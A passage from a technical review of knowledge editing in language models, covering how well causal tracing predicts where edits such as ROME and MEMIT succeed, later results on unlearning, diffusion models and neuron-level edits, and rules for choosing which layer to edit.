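*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT, which can edit thousands of facts at once and divides each change among several layers. Its designers also chose the layers by causal tracing. They repeated the tracing with frozen MLPs and picked the range of layers where freezing made a large difference. In GPT-J this was layers 4 to 9, counting the first layer as 1. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used a similar criterion to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B.

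For each fact, MEMIT first finds a hidden state z for the top layer of the range that would make the model give the new answer. If h is the current hidden state there, the MLPs have to supply the difference z − h between them. Working upwards, each layer contributes

(z − h) / (number of layers left, including this one)

With six layers, the lowest supplies a sixth of the difference. The next supplies a fifth of what remains, which is again a sixth of the original if nothing else has changed. But changing one layer alters the inputs to the layers above it, so h must be remeasured before each step.

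*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective. The main difference is that ROME requires the matrix to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimizes a sum of squared errors over old and new associations. For a single new key k, a MEMIT update to one layer makes a fraction q/(1 + q) of the requested change, where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k and C₀ is a weighted version of C. If q is 4, the fraction is 80%. The softer requirement lets MEMIT solve for many facts together. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one for 98.9% of the facts with MEMIT, but for only 50.2% with ROME applied repeatedly.

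### Three scores for an edit

Hase and colleagues used three scores, each of which is 1 for a perfect edit. The rewrite score measures how much the edit raises the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before))

If the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.10 to 0.91, the score is 0.81/0.90, or 0.9. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to other wordings of the prompt, which keep the subject's name and often begin with an unrelated sentence.

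The neighborhood score checks for side effects on similar subjects with the same true answer, such as other landmarks in Seattle:

neighborhood score = 1 − |p(after) − p(before)| / (largest possible change)

Here p is still the probability of "Paris", which should stay the same. If p rises from 0.10 to 0.28 for another landmark, the change is 0.18 out of a possible 0.90, so the score is 0.8.

Meng and colleagues had used simpler versions that count how often one answer is more probable than the other. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one for nearly all facts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the new answer just as well, but kept the true answer more probable for only 40.4% of neighbours. Editing the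 knowledge neurons selected by integrated gradients made the new answer more probable for only 28.7% of facts, compared with 22.2% in the unedited model.

### Testing 652 facts

Hase and colleagues took a tenth of the CounterFact dataset and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They edited each fact at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J. A typical edit was meant to change the model's answer for where the Autonomous University of Madrid is from Spain to Sweden.

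They also traced every fact, restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time. For each layer they took the largest normalized effect at any token. This gave them a tracing effect and a rewrite score for the same fact at the same layer.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer were slightly harder to edit there, the opposite of what one would expect. The correlation is statistically significant but explains less than 2% of the variance in edit success. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

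Hase and colleagues then used regression, which predicts one quantity from others. The usual measure of its success is R², the share of the variance that the predictions account for. An R² of zero means that the predictions are no better than guessing the overall average every time, and an R² of 100% means that they are perfect. These are the results for ROME's rewrite score:

| Information used | Prediction | R² |
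|---|---|---|
| Edit layer | The average score at that layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | One straight line for all layers | 1.6% |
| Both | A separate line for each layer | 94.8% |

The edit layer alone leaves 5.3% of the variance in edit success unexplained. Adding the tracing effect explains another 0.1 percentage points, about 2% of that remainder, so tracing is a weak predictor both in absolute terms and relative to what was left to explain.

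Many unsupervised heuristics, such as effective rank or matrix entropy on general text, give each layer one number that is the same for every fact. Adding this number can't improve a regression on layers, which already has a separate average for each layer. At best, the heuristic could reproduce those averages without trial edits.

### Nearly every ROME edit succeeds

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except layer 28, the last one. This leaves very little variation among the successful layers for tracing or any other method to predict. A correlation of −0.13 among edits that nearly all succeed is therefore weak evidence that tracing is uninformative.

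It also changes the meaning of the 94.7%. Layers that all average between 96% and 100% can't account for much variance, so nearly all of it must come from layer 28. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report fit this explanation, because they imply that the rewrite scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. That is roughly what we would see if one layer in eight or nine always scored 0 and the others always scored close to 1.

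Edits at layer 28, the last layer, would fail because ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject's last token, but the model predicts the answer at the end of the prompt. No attention follows the last layer's MLP, so the change can't move from one token to the other. The 94.7% therefore mostly reflects one layer where this kind of edit can't work, and it is of little use for choosing among the others.

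The other editing methods and scores give a fairer test because their results varied more within each layer. Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with MEMIT on five layers and with constrained fine-tuning, which trains the weights directly but limits how much each one can change. For these methods, the layer explained between 67.7% and 77.5% of the variance in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect explained only another 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, although at least 22% of the variance remained unexplained.

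ROME's paraphrase scores varied more too. The layer explained 27.9% of their variance, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. This gain may not mean that facts with larger tracing effects were easier to edit, because R² doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative. When Hase and colleagues averaged the three scores, facts with larger tracing effects scored somewhat lower at most layers. In GPT-2 XL, the layer explained between 49% and 70% of the variance in rewrite scores, depending on the editing method, and tracing added at most half a percentage point.

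The ceiling objection is therefore right about ROME's rewrite score, but it doesn't make causal tracing a good guide to editing, because tracing still predicted almost none of the variation when there was more of it to predict.

A high rewrite score is also a fairly lenient standard. Niu and colleagues found that ROME did much worse on tests that reversed the statement or used synonyms than on the edited statement. Meng and colleagues note that editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". A stricter score might vary more between layers, but Hase and colleagues' data can't show whether tracing would predict that variation.

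Another limitation of the regressions is that they include a term for each layer but none for each fact. Suppose edits to one fact score 0.9 at its tracing peak and 0.8 at other layers, while edits to another score 0.4 at its peak and 0.3 at other layers. Tracing would identify the better layer both times, but most of the variance in scores would come from the difference between the two facts. Comparing layers within each fact would test more directly whether to edit at the peak. This could hardly matter for ROME's rewrite score, since almost any layer works, but it could matter for the paraphrase score or for fine-tuning.

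### Making the edit resemble the trace

Causal tracing restores a true answer after noise has damaged the subject, while a normal edit inserts a false answer into a clean prompt. This difference might explain why the two don't match. To find out, Hase and colleagues compared the standard task, which they call error injection, with four variants:

- Tracing reversal trains the model to give, on the clean prompt, the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
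- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer. This used only the 489 facts whose true answer had a probability of at least 0.02.
- Fact amplification raises the probability of the true answer further.
- Fact forcing adds noise to the subject, as in tracing, and trains the model to give the true answer anyway.

Fact forcing has little practical use, but it is the closest to causal tracing because both have the same input and goal. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that the layer explains. The second is the gain in percentage points from adding the tracing effect.

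| Task | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 |
| Tracing reversal | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 |
| Fact amplification | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 |

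The paper gives inconsistent figures for the layer in tracing reversal with one-layer fine-tuning: 29.4% in its main chart and 6.7% elsewhere. With either figure, tracing adds at most 0.2 points.

For erasure, tracing added at most 0.3 points for any of the four methods. This result is perhaps the most surprising, because removing an old fact would seem to require finding it, even if inserting a new one might work anywhere.

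Tracing helped most with fact forcing, where it explained about 3 more percentage points of the variance in edit success for fine-tuning. This is close to 9% of the variance that the layer had left unexplained, so the relationship does seem real. Hase and colleagues attribute it to the noisy subject. They argue that the choice of answer can't be the reason, because amplification also uses the true answer and its results resemble those for error injection. Whether the edit raises or lowers a probability doesn't seem to matter either. Even for fact forcing, they found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

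Editing five layers instead of one didn't make causal tracing a better predictor of edit success, even though the edited layers could then be exactly the five that tracing restored.

### Robustness checks

Hase and colleagues varied most parts of the experiment:

- They used the question-answering dataset zsRE instead of CounterFact. Tracing alone explained 4.2% of the variance in ROME's rewrite score, and the layer alone explained 79.5%.
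- In place of causal tracing, they set the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero in five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability disappeared. This didn't predict edit success either.
- They restored ten layers at a time instead of five, with nearly identical results.
- They measured the tracing effect only at the subject's last token, where ROME makes its change. There was no positive correlation at any layer.
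- They went back to Meng and colleagues' original measures, which aren't normalized. The correlation at layer 6 was −0.006.
- They repeated error injection and fact forcing in GPT-2 XL. The largest gain from tracing was about 2 points.
- They limited the analysis to the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. For ROME, the layer explained 92.7% of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 92.9%.

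In the last check, tracing predicted edit success no better for facts that seemed to be in only a few layers. This rules out the explanation that tracing predicts little because most facts are spread over many layers, so that an edit at almost any layer would change part of the fact. The other checks are limited to two models from 2021 or earlier, short statements or questions about a single relation, and edits to MLP weights.

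### Individual facts and layer averages

Meng and colleagues had earlier compared tracing with editing and reported a strong match. They applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL and averaged the results over facts. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalized best to paraphrases around the 18th layer, which is within the early site that tracing had found.

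This doesn't conflict with Hase and colleagues' results, because one group tested a claim about averages across facts and the other tested a claim about individual facts. Suppose the average trace peaks at layer 6, and layer 6 is also the best place to edit every fact. The average trace then predicts the best layer correctly, but if the Space Needle's own trace peaks at layer 18, editing that fact at layer 18 will work less well than editing it at layer 6. The traces for many of the 652 facts did peak outside layers 4 to 9, which MEMIT edits, and ROME still had an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6.

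A match between averages is also weaker evidence than a match between hundreds of individual facts. Within one model, the averages form two smooth curves that are both high in the middle layers, so depth confounds the comparison. The best layer depends on the editing method too. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues chose layer 21 for ordinary fine-tuning and layer 0 for constrained fine-tuning, counting from zero. Both methods have the same facts and traces, so the traces can't determine which layer is best.

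The best layer to edit also depends on how edits are scored. Hase and colleagues added a measure of whether an edit damages the model's general idea of the subject. They had the original model write short texts beginning with the subject's name and "is a", then checked how much the edit raised the perplexity of those texts. Later layers generally did better on this measure, while earlier layers did better on most of the others. Including it in the overall score made the layers' scores more alike and moved the best layers slightly towards the middle.

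### Why an edit can work where the fact isn't stored

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at others. They summarize their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." For example, layers 16 to 20 might supply the Space Needle's location, while an edit at layer 6 adds a vector strong enough to outweigh what those layers add.

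This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. But Hase and colleagues point out that later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT as evidence that swapping layers has little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both could be true if swapping nearby layers is mostly harmless and swapping distant ones isn't.

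*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a more mechanical explanation, in which the edited layer need not have any role in recalling the fact. It starts from a network with three neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output y always equals the input x, and only h₃ carries x to the output. The first neuron varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the paper calls it dormant.

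Suppose x is 1, and we replace the activations' component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with its value from a run where x is 5. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as for x = 5, although h₃, the only neuron that normally carries x to the output, is still 1. The intervention uses the information in the first neuron to activate the second, which then affects the output through a path that the network never uses by itself.

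The paper reports the same effect for facts in GPT-2 XL. Changing an MLP's activations along a single direction could switch the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. But replacing all of that MLP's activations with those for a landmark in Rome had a negligible effect, so the layer wasn't normally supplying the answer. The single-direction change also stopped working without the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero.

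ROME edits were roughly equivalent to an intervention of this kind across a wide range of middle layers. When the researchers removed the ignored part from the equivalent interventions, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. They expect that a suitable direction exists in almost any MLP between the components that pass the information along. If so, ROME needs only a layer where the activations identify the subject and where a new vector can still affect the answer.

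This argument explains better than the idea of overriding why ROME works at so many layers, and it predicts the failure at layer 28. It doesn't fully explain all the results, because the equivalence is approximate and applies to rank-one edits. It doesn't directly cover fine-tuning, which showed almost as little connection with tracing as ROME did.

Hase and colleagues still see some value in causal tracing. They think it helped reveal the role of early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token, and ROME does work better on average at that token than at others. They add that nobody has yet tested this choice of token fact by fact, as they did for the choice of layer. They think tracing and editing are ways to answer different questions.

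The distinction also affects how researchers can check a proposed location. Many studies locate a component, change it, and treat the resulting change in the model's behaviour as confirmation. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ask how strong this evidence is. When ROME edits are judged by the rewrite score, it is very weak, because an edit at a randomly chosen layer of GPT-J would nearly always have succeeded too.

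## Later tests with newer models, deletion and unlearning

Hase and colleagues worked with two older models and mostly with edits that replace one answer with another. Later researchers have tried stronger edits, newer kinds of model, and removing knowledge. Most also found that a fact's location is a poor guide to where a change will work, but two groups report that choosing the right location helps considerably.

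### The best possible edit at a location

Wang and Veitch argue that testing a location requires the best possible edit there, because a poor edit can fail even in the right place. They studied truthfulness, a general behaviour rather than a stored fact, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up its attention layers). An existing method, inference-time intervention, trains a classifier on each head's output to tell truthful answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads whose classifiers are most accurate. It then shifts each selected head's output in the direction from the average false answer to the average truthful one.

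Location seemed to matter a lot for this edit. Editing the 16 selected heads worked much better than editing 16 random sets of the same size, which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. But the choice of heads and the added vector come from the same activations. If a head's output barely distinguishes true answers from false ones, its vector will be mostly noise, so the edit could fail there because of the vector rather than the location.

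To find a better edit, Wang and Veitch adapted a method for training whole models on human preferences:

1. Pair truthful and false answers to the same question, using the 817 questions of the TruthfulQA dataset.
2. In each layer, let o be the combined output of all the heads and W the matrix that converts it into an update to the residual stream. Add (a · o)Wb to the stream, where a and b are new vectors.
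3. Fix b at zero except in the entries that belong to the chosen heads.
4. Train a and b to make the truthful answers more likely relative to the false ones.

The resulting edit at the 16 selected heads was about as good as training the output matrices of all the heads. But it was often just as good at 16 random heads, including sets where the simpler edit had failed, so its success at the selected heads isn't strong evidence that truthfulness is located there. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the result for all the heads, and the classifier hadn't been especially accurate on any of the five.

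If those 24 heads are representative, editing about 200 of the 1,024 heads would succeed. Suppose truthfulness were stored in a single head and editing that head always succeeded. Edits to other heads would still succeed about a fifth of the time, so a success would raise the odds of having found the right head only about fivefold, from 1 to 1,023 to roughly 1 to 213. For sets of 16 heads, a success would hardly change the odds. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of storage, even if the edit works well.

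The experiment has some limits. There may be many ways to make a model more truthful, while a fact about one landmark could be confined to a smaller part of the model. The edit also wasn't completely local, because a · o depends on every head in the layer. Only the added vector is restricted to the chosen heads. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers rather than the text the model writes.

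### Diffusion language models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared tracing with editing in models that don't write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and repeatedly fills in the ones it predicts with the most confidence until none are left. Each prediction can use the text on both sides of the blank. The two main models were LLaDA, trained from scratch, and Dream, which started from the weights of the conventional model Qwen2.5.

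In both models, causal tracing found the familiar early site in the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. The peaks were lower than in conventional models of the same size, even for facts that a model and its conventional counterpart were equally confident about. Park and Jo then checked the result with two other methods. One multiplies each MLP's output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and the other sets the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs to zero. They also applied MEMIT to four neighbouring layers at a time, moving up one layer after each test. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the layers matched the ranking from tracing, where 1 is a perfect match.

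| Compared with causal tracing | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Ablation of MLP outputs | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success of edits | 0.98 | 0.33 |

In Dream, the three localization methods agree almost perfectly with each other but not with the editing results. Their scores fall after the early-to-middle layers, while edits still work well in later layers. The figure of 0.33 may exaggerate the mismatch, because small differences decide the order of the layers when many work about equally well. But that also means the trace doesn't help much in choosing among them.

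The 0.98 for LLaDA is weaker support for tracing than it looks. It is based on averages over facts, so depth could again explain the match, and Park and Jo traced facts from a different dataset than the ones they edited. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Hase and colleagues' results for individual facts.

Park and Jo also found that in a smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, the trace peaked at the subject's first token, but edits worked better at its last token. Edits succeeded 62% of the time at the first token, compared with 91% at the last.

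Longer answers caused a different problem. Edits to LLaDA succeeded for 92% of one-token answers but only 27% of four-token answers, while success in the conventional LLaMA-3 fell only from 98% to 89%. MEMIT had searched for its new vector with every blank empty, but LLaDA processes partly completed answers as it generates text. When Park and Jo included such partial answers in the search, success on four-token answers rose to 73%, even though they edited the same layers. Failed edits can therefore be as misleading as successful ones about where a fact is stored.

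### Unlearning in the right and the wrong place

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlearning depends more on location than editing does. It used a dataset of 4,000 questions about invented authors, and the model had to forget a tenth of the questions.

Lee and colleagues first compared three ways of choosing which 10% of the value vectors an unlearning method may change. One was the contribution score, the unsupervised heuristic that Chang and colleagues had tested on planted sentences. The other two, MemFlex and WAGLE, use gradients. Since any method can increase forgetting by damaging the model more, Lee and colleagues mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions and measured forgetting and retention for each mixture. AUES is the area under the curve of forgetting against retention. MU95 is the quality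 of forgetting when general performance has dropped to 95% of its original level. Higher is better for both, which for MU95 means closer to zero.

| Value vectors chosen by | Llama-3.1-8B: AUES, MU95 | OLMo-2-7B: AUES, MU95 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.529, −14.87 | 0.582, −14.13 |
| Contribution score | 0.522, −16.84 | 0.542, −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491, −15.97 | 0.508, −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525, −16.61 | 0.517, −15.17 |

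Random choice did best on every measure. The contribution score is meant for ranking value vectors, but MemFlex and WAGLE are not, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. Still, WAGLE also did slightly worse than random choice when Lee and colleagues used it in its original form, on individual weights.

These methods may simply have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew the right ones:

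1. Train a model on the authors it should remember.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the authors it should later forget.
3. Unlearn these authors by changing only the vectors from step 2.
4. Start again from the model after step 2, and unlearn by changing a different random 10%.

They did this with four unlearning methods, two models and both measures, for a total of 16 comparisons. The planted vectors did better in nine and the others in seven. No difference was close to statistically significant, with every p-value above 0.3.

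Lee and colleagues also tried a more direct form of unlearning, which trains each MLP's output to match that of the model from step 1. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones.

Suppose that planting a fact added a vector d to one neuron's value vector. On a question about the fact, this neuron has an activation of 2, so it adds an extra 2d to the output. If another neuron has an activation of 4, training can cancel the 2d by subtracting d/2 from that neuron's value vector. The fact then disappears from the output, although the planted weights are unchanged. But if the question is reworded so that the first neuron's activation is still 2 and the second's is only 1, the second neuron cancels just a quarter of the 2d. Unlearning in the wrong place can therefore look complete on one set of questions and be incomplete on another.

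The set of wrong vectors was also large for only 400 questions, since 10% of the Llama model's value vectors is about 46,000. Both sets were random, so they were spread over the layers in the same way, and the result doesn't show whether some layers are better than others.

Lee and colleagues didn't test whether further training could bring the forgotten answers back, but Boglioni and colleagues did, using the invented people in LACUNA. After unlearning, they trained the models on other people's details and then tried 200 times to extract the supposedly forgotten ones. For email addresses, the method that could change only the planted weights leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driving licences, SimNPO, which can change any weight, did equally well. The two methods have different training objectives, so the advantage for email addresses may not be due to location alone.

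Properties of a model other than where it stores facts also affect unlearning. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning methods the same and varied only the model. The trade-off between forgetting and retention was consistently better in models where the knowledge to forget shared less structure with other knowledge.

### Locations that shift during training

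A location might also be correct when researchers find it but wrong soon afterwards. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits (the connected components that carry out a task) while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The circuits changed substantially during training, even for a task where the model was already more than 85% accurate. The attention parts changed much more than the MLP parts.

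They then trained only the 800 components in a task's original circuit. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. The benefit therefore seems to come from training fewer weights, not from choosing the ones in the circuit.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to a time lag. The original circuit leaves out components that the task would have come to use, and freezing them hinders training. As evidence, they report clearly better results on arithmetic when they trained only the circuit that a previous round of ordinary fine-tuning had produced. That isn't a practical method, since it requires doing the training first. The results may also have improved because fine-tuning had already identified which weights were useful to change, whatever those weights had stored before.

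Facts should suffer less from this problem because they depend more on MLPs. When Chen and colleagues made a model unlearn hazardous biology, targeting the original circuit worked slightly better than targeting random components. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to 26.4% with the circuit, 28.4% with random components and 31.5% with the whole model. Accuracy on general science questions was 45.7%, 44.1% and 46.7%, in the same order. The biology questions have four options, so all three methods came fairly close to the 25% expected by chance and had little room to differ. Chen and colleagues think that small successes like this one, on tasks where circuits happen to move slowly, have made localization look more reliable than it is.

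### Editing where the model looks facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. In their experiments, editing the components it selected was often no better than updating the whole model. But they attribute this to the kind of localization causal tracing provides, and report that a different kind works much better.

Guo and colleagues divide factual recall into two stages. First, lookup MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream, such as the sport an athlete plays. Later components then extract that information and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that methods like causal tracing, which measure only the effect on the output, tend to select the extraction components. Editing those components can change the answer to one kind of question but leave the old fact in the residual stream,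 where other components can still read it.

To find the lookup MLPs for athletes, they trained a classifier on the hidden states after each layer to predict the sport, and selected the layers where its accuracy rose fastest. The CounterFact dataset has too many different answers for this to work, so there they first identified the components that affect the answer directly. They then measured how much each MLP affects the answer through those components, by corrupting only the connection between that MLP and the components.

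They fine-tuned the selected MLPs in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B and compared the results with those for other selections with the same number of weights. One task was to change the sport of 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions about these athletes, models with edited lookup MLPs gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than any others. On CounterFact, editing the lookup MLPs also did best on multiple-choice questions and paraphrases, with slightly fewer side effects on similar facts.

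They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This brought back about 20% of the old answers when the edit had targeted lookup MLPs, but up to 63% when it had followed causal tracing. Similarly, after edits based on causal tracing, classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers.

The multiple-choice and retraining results are the more convincing ones, since Guo and colleagues had used classifiers to choose the layers. However, retraining was informative for only one task, because in the others the old answers were too easy or too hard to recover. When the task was to change the sport of every player of one sport, most selections did about equally well. Also, the random MLPs used for comparison could come from any depth, so any MLPs at a similar depth might have done as well as the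 lookup MLPs.

Causal tracing's poor performance here is a bit odd, because Meng and colleagues had used it to argue that the model retrieves facts about the subject in the middle MLPs. The results may differ because Guo and colleagues ranked all components by their effect, while ROME and MEMIT edit only MLPs from the early site.

### Editing twenty neurons

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, also report better edits from better localization, but at the level of neurons. Their method, FiNE, scores each neuron at the last token of the prompt by

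score(i) = hᵢ(e · vᵢ)

where e is the output vector of the current answer. This is the neuron's direct effect on the answer's score. Unlike the contribution score, it takes the value vector's direction into account, but computing it requires the answer, so it isn't unsupervised.

FiNE selects about 20 neurons per fact, leaving out the last few layers, and learns a vector to add to each of their value vectors. In LLaMA-2-7B this changes about 97,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME. To test whether the selection matters, Pan and colleagues repeated the edits without the localization step, using random neurons in the case of FiNE. These are the results for LLaMA-2, in percent:

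| Method | New answer given | New answer under another name for the subject | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 49.1 |
| ROME without localization | 96.8 | 70.2 | 62.9 |
| FiNE | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| FiNE with random neurons | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 |

FiNE's most striking advantage over ROME is in the last column. ROME's key represents only the subject, so editing one fact can easily change others. For instance, after ROME changed the actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher, the model also gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic instead of Seattle. But FiNE kept nearly all of this advantage when it edited random neurons, so localization can't explain much of it. The advantage more likely comes from changing so few weights.

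Localization seems to help the edit carry over to other names for the subject, adding 16 points in LLaMA-2 and 11 in LLaMA-3. In both models it makes almost no difference to whether the edit works on the original prompt, but in GPT-J, success on that prompt fell from 99.8% to 85.6% with random neurons.

Some of the gain may be due to depth, since FiNE mostly selects neurons in the higher layers. When Pan and colleagues restricted it to layer 5 of LLaMA-2, the score for other names was 73.7%, about the same as for random neurons. At layer 20, it was 87.3%. Choosing random neurons from the higher layers would show how much the particular neurons matter, but they don't report this comparison.

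### Whether the measures explain the disagreement

The studies judge success quite differently.

| Study | Main measure of success | Advantage of the chosen location |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Probability of the new answer, mostly on the edited prompt | Almost none |
| Wang and Veitch | Truthful and informative answers | None over many random heads |
| Lee and colleagues | Forgetting weighed against retention | None |
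| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy on the target task and another task | None for arithmetic, small for biology |
| Guo and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions and resistance to retraining | Large for individual athletes |
| Pan and colleagues | Other names for the subject and other facts about it | Clear for names, mixed for other facts |

This explains part of the disagreement. In Pan and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, localization has almost no benefit when only the edited prompt is tested but a clear benefit when the test uses another name, so a researcher could draw either conclusion from the same edits. Guo and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since their largest gains came from a question format they hadn't used for editing.

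Causal tracing does little better under a stricter measure. Tracing explained only a little more of the variation in Hase and colleagues' paraphrase scores than in their rewrite scores, and it did badly on the tests where lookup MLPs did well. The two groups that found a benefit both chose locations by a method other than tracing, so their results contradict the general claim that localization is useless for editing, but not the specific result about tracing.

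The studies also differ in what they compare. Lee and colleagues compared two random sets of value vectors spread over all the layers, which differ only in whether they hold the planted information. Guo and colleagues compared components with different jobs, usually at different depths. Both could be right if the stage of recall at which one intervenes matters but the choice of neurons within that stage does not. Testing this would mean repeating Lee and colleagues' experiment with the same unlearning method in both places, then checking reworded questions and trying to retrain the forgotten answers.

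## Rules for choosing which layer to edit

Editing a model requires picking a layer, even when nobody knows where the model stores the fact. ROME and MEMIT use the same layers for every fact. Since Hase and colleagues found that the layer matters far more than the tracing effect, several groups have looked for better ways to choose it. Some of their rules use statistics from an ordinary forward pass, and these are the simple heuristics that have come closest to practical use.

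Most of these rules are meant for sequential editing, which makes hundreds or thousands of edits to the same model one after another. Each edit can damage the earlier ones, so a choice of layer that hardly affects a single edit may matter a lot after a thousand. The usual baseline is AlphaEdit, an extension of MEMIT that limits each weight change to directions in which activations on ordinary text are close to zero. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, AlphaEdit always edits layers 4 to 8, counting from zero as these papers do.

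The usual scores run from 0 to 1. Reliability is the share of edited prompts that get the new answer, generalization is that share for paraphrases of those prompts, and locality is the share of unrelated prompts whose answers stay the same.

### Activation size in MOSE

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, assume that a layer is relevant to a fact if it responds strongly to it. Their method, MOSE, therefore starts by looking for the layer with the largest activation norm ‖h‖, the square root of its activation energy. By itself this would be an unsupervised heuristic, with all the problems of comparing layers by size. But it is only the first step. The final choice is the layer with the lowest value of

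score = ‖v\* − Wk\*‖ / (‖W‖₂ × ‖h‖)

where W is the layer's output matrix, ‖W‖₂ is its largest singular value, and k\* and v\* are the key and the new value from ROME, computed for that layer. (The published formula divides by the activation vector itself, which presumably means its length.)

The numerator is the change in the layer's output that would produce the new answer. The denominator is the longest output the matrix could give for an activation vector of that length. So the rule picks the layer where the required change is relatively smallest, which may not be the layer with the largest activations, as in this made-up example:

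| Layer | Activation norm | Largest singular value | Required change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 12 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |

The first step would choose layer 10, but the final rule chooses layer 20.

Rescaling all of a layer's neurons by the same factor doesn't change the final score, so the score also avoids one of the problems with activation size. But finding v\* requires the new answer and a gradient search, so the complete rule isn't unsupervised.

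After 4,000 edits from CounterFact, Llama-3-8B scored 0.989 for reliability, 0.986 for generalization and 0.897 for locality with MOSE, compared with 0.902, 0.826 and 0.783 with AlphaEdit. Much of this advantage may come from the way MOSE changes the weights. Other methods add something to a weight matrix W, while MOSE replaces W with RW. Because the matrix R rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, W and RW have the same singular values. MOSE can therefore change thousands of facts without changing any singular value, which confirms in a real model that singular values can't be used to tell which facts a matrix holds.

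To test the layer rule separately, Xu and colleagues compared three versions of MOSE on Llama-3-8B. Editing the selected layer worked better than editing the fixed layer that ROME uses, and editing the selected layer with its two neighbours worked best. The last version changes three matrices instead of one, so only the first two test the rule. They don't report which layers the rule selected or how well editing a random layer would have worked. ROME's default layer in this model is layer 5, so simply choosing a later layer might have produced the same improvement.

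### Statistical dependence in LOKI

Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, propose a rule that is closer to a true unsupervised heuristic. It needs one forward pass over a small batch of texts, with no gradients and no trial edits. Each layer gets the score

score = λ₁ × HSIC(activations, final output) − λ₂ × HSIC(input, activations)

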